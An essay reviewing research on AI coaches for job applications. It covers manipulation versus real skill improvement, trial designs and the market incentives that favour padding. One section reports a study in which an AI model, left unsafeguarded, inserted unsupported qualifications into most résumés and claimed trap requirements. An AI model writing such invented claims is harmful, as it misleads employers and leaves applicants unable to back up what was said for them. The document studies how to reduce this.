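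Whether an applicant chooses manipulation or improvement also depends on how close she is to being accepted. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people just short of the cut-off choose manipulation, which is risky but takes little effort, over improvement, which is certain but takes more. If improvement takes enough effort, everyone who tries to raise their score manipulates it. A coach that only makes polishing easier pushes people towards manipulation, and making learning easier counters this.

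### Knowing what counts as improvement

The example assumes that study makes people better at the job. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that leads people to improve is at least as hard as finding out what causes what. They mention rewards for punctuality, which the evidence suggests don't raise productivity, though one might expect them to. A coach that trained applicants to be punctual because good workers tend to be punctual might likewise fail to make them better workers.

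An evaluator doesn't always have to score skill directly. An engineer's skill affects how well she explains an old project, but learning to explain it may not make her a better engineer. Scoring the explanation still leads her to learn if the easiest way to explain the project well is to understand it properly. If an AI coach can write a convincing explanation for her to memorize, understanding the project may no longer be the easiest way.

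*Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) proposes learning what causes improvement from how applicants respond to changes in criteria. For instance, a software company could start rewarding open-source work, then check whether applicants who took it up for that reason became better programmers. The company would have to change its criteria deliberately and follow people long enough to see the result.

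### The parts of a coach

A developer could judge a coach by how much it changes what people can do alone. This would mean comparing an applicant's score before coaching with her score on a new task some weeks later, done without the coach. Developers can't measure this after every reply, so they would mostly use it to choose between versions of the coach. They would also have to keep changing the tasks, or the coach would teach people to pass one test.

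The table lists the parts such a coach might have and how well researchers have tested each one.

| Part | Status | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Draw out true experiences before drafting | Partly tested | Match scores for one candidate; a trial planned for about 4,000 people |
| Refuse unsupported claims | Tested, with incomplete success | 180 runs with invented résumés |
| Identify real gaps and set practice for them | Partly tested | Separate studies of skill assessments and of feedback |
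| Show examples | Tested for cover letters | Experiments with an unaided test |
| Withdraw help over time | Only proposed | None for job applicants |
| Record what the AI contributed | Partly built, but not tested | One résumé tool tracks the source of its text; nobody has measured how accurately |

Before writing anything for the analyst who had done forecasting for years but called it "demand planning", the coach should ask what she did in each job and what decisions depended on her work. Abhinav's tool finds missing experience by searching a person's old résumés. Its largest gain was 23 points, for a senior data analyst job, because it recovered ten-year-old experience with data dashboards that the current résumé left out. A conversation could also recover work that no résumé ever mentioned.

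Baier, Meyer and Shinde (2025), in *AI-supported Skills Elicitation, Personalized Information, and Youth Unemployment in South Africa*, registered a trial of this idea with unemployed people aged 18 to 35. A chatbot called Compass helps them recall earlier work, including informal work, and builds a CV from it. The planned outcomes include interviews, job offers and earnings about three months later. Of the 4,000 participants, 2,000 would be offered the chatbot, but only 200 would get a simple form for picking skills from a list. By a rough calculation, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 standard deviations or more between the chatbot and the form, so it may not show whether any benefit comes from the conversation itself.

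### Keeping invented claims out

Takano (2026) found in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* that keeping a coach from writing unsupported claims is harder than it sounds. The study had Claude Sonnet 4.6 improve ten invented résumés for two job adverts each, several times. As a trap, each advert contained one requirement the candidate didn't meet. A model from another company then compared the results with a list of the candidate's true experience.

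| | No safeguard | Told not to add facts | Checked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés with an unsupported claim | 97% | 50% | 75% |
| Unsupported claims per résumé | 6.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Résumés that claimed the trap requirement | 47% | 5% | 2% |
| Rated fit with the advert (1–5) | 4.88 | 4.55 | 4.75 |

"Unsupported claims" here include both invented experience and small changes, such as dropping the word "basic" from a description of someone's skills. Without a safeguard, a newer model, Claude Fable 5, still made at least one unsupported claim in 18 of 20 résumés.

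Takano, the human reviewer, caught every invented name but missed nearly half of the plausible new claims. An applicant checking her own résumé would know her history better but have less reason to object to a flattering mistake. Takano suggests highlighting each change next to the original text. The coach could also link every sentence to something the applicant told it and ask her about any sentence without a link. Combining an instruction with a human check is an obvious next step, which Takano left for later work.

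### From gaps to practice

If the analyst says she has never used SQL, the coach should leave it off the résumé and put it on a list of things to practise. Jobseekers seem to want this. In *Let's Get You Hired* (2025), participants valued AI feedback that named the most important gaps between their résumé and a job and explained how to address them. The study reports their opinions of the advice but doesn't show that the advice was right.

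A short test would also identify someone's gaps better than a résumé, because people leave out things they can do and overrate others. Kiss, Garlick and colleagues (2024), in *Jobseekers’ Beliefs about Comparative Advantage and (Mis)Directed Search*, told young South Africans how they had scored on standard tests of job skills. The jobseekers didn't search harder, but they shifted their search towards jobs that valued their stronger skills, and their earnings rose substantially. This is good evidence for honest assessment, although the benefit came from applying for more suitable jobs, not from closing a gap. The experiment with novice counsellors suggests that, during practice, the coach should comment on each attempt instead of just providing more rehearsal.

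Examples can teach people the form of a good application, as Lira and colleagues found for cover letters. They also cite research in which people learned more when they tried alone before using AI than when they used AI first. So the coach could ask for a first attempt, then show an example from a different career. An analyst could copy how a nurse's letter presents evidence but would have to supply her own.

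The coach could then withdraw its help gradually. For an applicant's first application, it might show a full example and comment on every paragraph. For the second, it might offer only questions, and for the third, it might give no help until she had finished. If her unaided work got worse, it would bring some help back. This is a reasonable plan, but the coaching experiments so far removed the tool all at once, so they don't show whether gradual withdrawal works better.

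Finally, the coach would record which facts came from the applicant, which wording came from the AI, and what the applicant changed. She would use this record mainly to see what she needs to be able to explain in an interview. Abhinav's tool already does part of this. It fills the entries for past employers only with material from the candidate's own records, and keeps other AI-written suggestions out of the finished résumé. It invented no company names in 18 runs, but nobody checked how accurately it tracked the source of each statement.

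### A trial that could tell substance from surface

To test the whole coach, researchers could recruit applicants for one kind of job and randomly give them the coach, an ordinary chatbot, or a well-organized handbook. The handbook matters because it matched or beat an AI coach on most measures in the negotiation study. The trial would then run as follows:

1. Before any coaching, everyone does a short supervised task and answers an interview question alone.
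2. Everyone prepares an application with the help they were assigned.
3. The next day, and again three months later, everyone does a new task and answers new questions without help.
4. Experienced recruiters rate the applications and the unaided answers without knowing who had which kind of help.
5. Everyone does a paid day of real work, and supervisors who haven't seen the applications rate it.

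The last step avoids a problem that weakened the evidence from Freelancer.com, where only people who got the job had a performance rating. But to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations reliably, the trial would need about 1,600 people in each group, and paying 4,800 people $100 each for a day's work would cost $480,000. A smaller trial could detect only larger effects.

Lira and colleagues' experiments show that the unaided tests are practical. In the first experiment, 87% of participants came back the next day, and only 2.9% admitted to using outside help. The researchers also had a second AI model, Claude, grade the letters, in case GPT-4o favoured its own style. A trial of a coach should go further and use human ratings as the main outcome, since the coach may have taught people to write in ways that a language model rates highly.

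The results would have different meanings depending on which measures improved, compared with the handbook group.

| Aided application | Unaided answers | Day of work | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | No change | No change | Surface, supplied by the tool |
| Better | Better | No change | Surface that applicants have learned to produce themselves |
| Better | Better | Better | Substance, possibly with some surface |
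| No change | No change | Better | Substance that evaluators don't notice |

To find out whether the coach improved both substance and surface, researchers would compare the work of coached and uncoached applicants whose applications got the same rating. Suppose the coached group does better work on average, but coached applicants rated 8 do worse work than uncoached applicants rated 8. Then the coach has improved people's work and also led recruiters to overrate them.

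The researchers should also calculate how closely recruiters' ratings match the quality of work within each group. This measures screening accuracy, which a coach could improve without teaching applicants anything new, for example by helping them describe their experience clearly. To see what happens when coaching is common, the researchers could give the coach to every applicant for some job openings and to only half the applicants for others. If coached applicants do well only when their rivals have no coach, some of the benefit comes from displacing those rivals.

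A trial in Kenya, described in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026), already has some of these features. It randomly assigned about 4,000 jobseekers to a human mentor, Compass, both or neither. Six to nine months later, it will measure their employment, their earnings, and how well their jobs match the preferences they stated beforehand. It also tests whether a follow-up conversation about planning and motivation adds anything to the AI's recommendation. But its main outcomes all concern jobseekers, so it won't show whether employers judged applicants more accurately.

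### Why an honest coach may lose customers

People pay for application coaching because they want to get in. In Takano's experiment, résumés written with no safeguard got the highest ratings for fit with the advert, partly because they claimed qualifications that the candidates didn't have. A customer comparing two tools by match score would therefore choose the one that invents qualifications.

Customers also can't easily tell when they have learned something. Lira and colleagues' participants learned more from the AI tool than from practising alone, but they didn't report learning more. Another 150 people, asked to imagine paying for help, were willing to pay an average of 28 cents for the AI tool and 38 cents for a human editor, although the tool taught at least as well. Sellers have little reason to build a coach that teaches if buyers can't recognize one.

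An honest coach may lose users even if it serves them better. In an invented example, an applicant sends 30 applications. With an honest coach, 14% lead to an interview and a third of the interviews lead to an offer, so she can expect about four interviews and 1.4 offers. With a coach that pads her résumé, 18% lead to an interview, but only a sixth of the interviews lead to an offer because she can't back up her claims. She can expect about five interviews and 0.9 offers. The padding coach looks better for weeks, and one person's results vary too much for her to notice that it leads to fewer offers.

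This is less of a problem for applicants who want a job they can keep. The jobseekers in Kiss and colleagues' experiments benefited from accurate information about their skills, though some of it was presumably unwelcome. But researchers provided that information, and it is hard to know how many jobseekers would have paid for it.

### Free coaching, disclosure and shared standards

Evaluators could provide coaching themselves, as the developers of the Belgian medical admissions test did with their free booklet. Evaluators know what they are looking for and have no commercial reason to flatter applicants. Free coaching also reaches people who can't afford paid coaching, though it may still reach well-informed applicants first.

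The main objection is that an employer gains little by teaching people it will reject, so it may explain only its own selection process. Applicants may also hide their weaknesses from a coach that belongs to the employer. A promise to keep coaching records from recruiters would help only if applicants believed it. Public job services and charities are better placed in both respects. Compass, for example, works with a national job platform in South Africa and local organisations in Kenya, so an applicant doesn't have to reveal her weaknesses to the company she hopes to join.

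Disclosure rules would require applicants to say what AI did, perhaps by attaching the coach's record. In the earlier model of hidden AI use, disclosure removes one source of error. But evaluators already seem to penalize AI writing, so applicants who disclose it honestly may fare worse than those who lie. Applicants can also easily get around the record by generating a letter elsewhere and typing it in by hand. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour note that examining drafts and asking writers to explain their reasoning takes substantial resources and still leaves uncertainty. They expect some institutions to give up and judge the text alone.

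It may be more useful to ask companies that sell AI coaches to publish how often their tools make unsupported claims and how much users improve on an unaided test. Independent testers can measure both, though customers can't.

For such figures to be comparable, companies would need shared standards, such as the same test résumés and trial design. Once sales depend on a benchmark, developers will train their tools to do well on it, so testers would have to keep some résumés secret and replace them often. A result for one version of a coach may also not hold for the next, and frequent trials would favour large companies. The biggest weakness is that nobody has to use an approved coach, and anyone can ask a general chatbot to write the whole letter.

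Applicants would have more reason to choose a coach that teaches if evaluators rewarded what it taught. In the effort example, an employer creates demand for AI polishing if the letter carries half of the marks, and for teaching if a supervised task carries three quarters. But supervised tasks cost more to run than letters do to read, and they favour applicants who have time to study.
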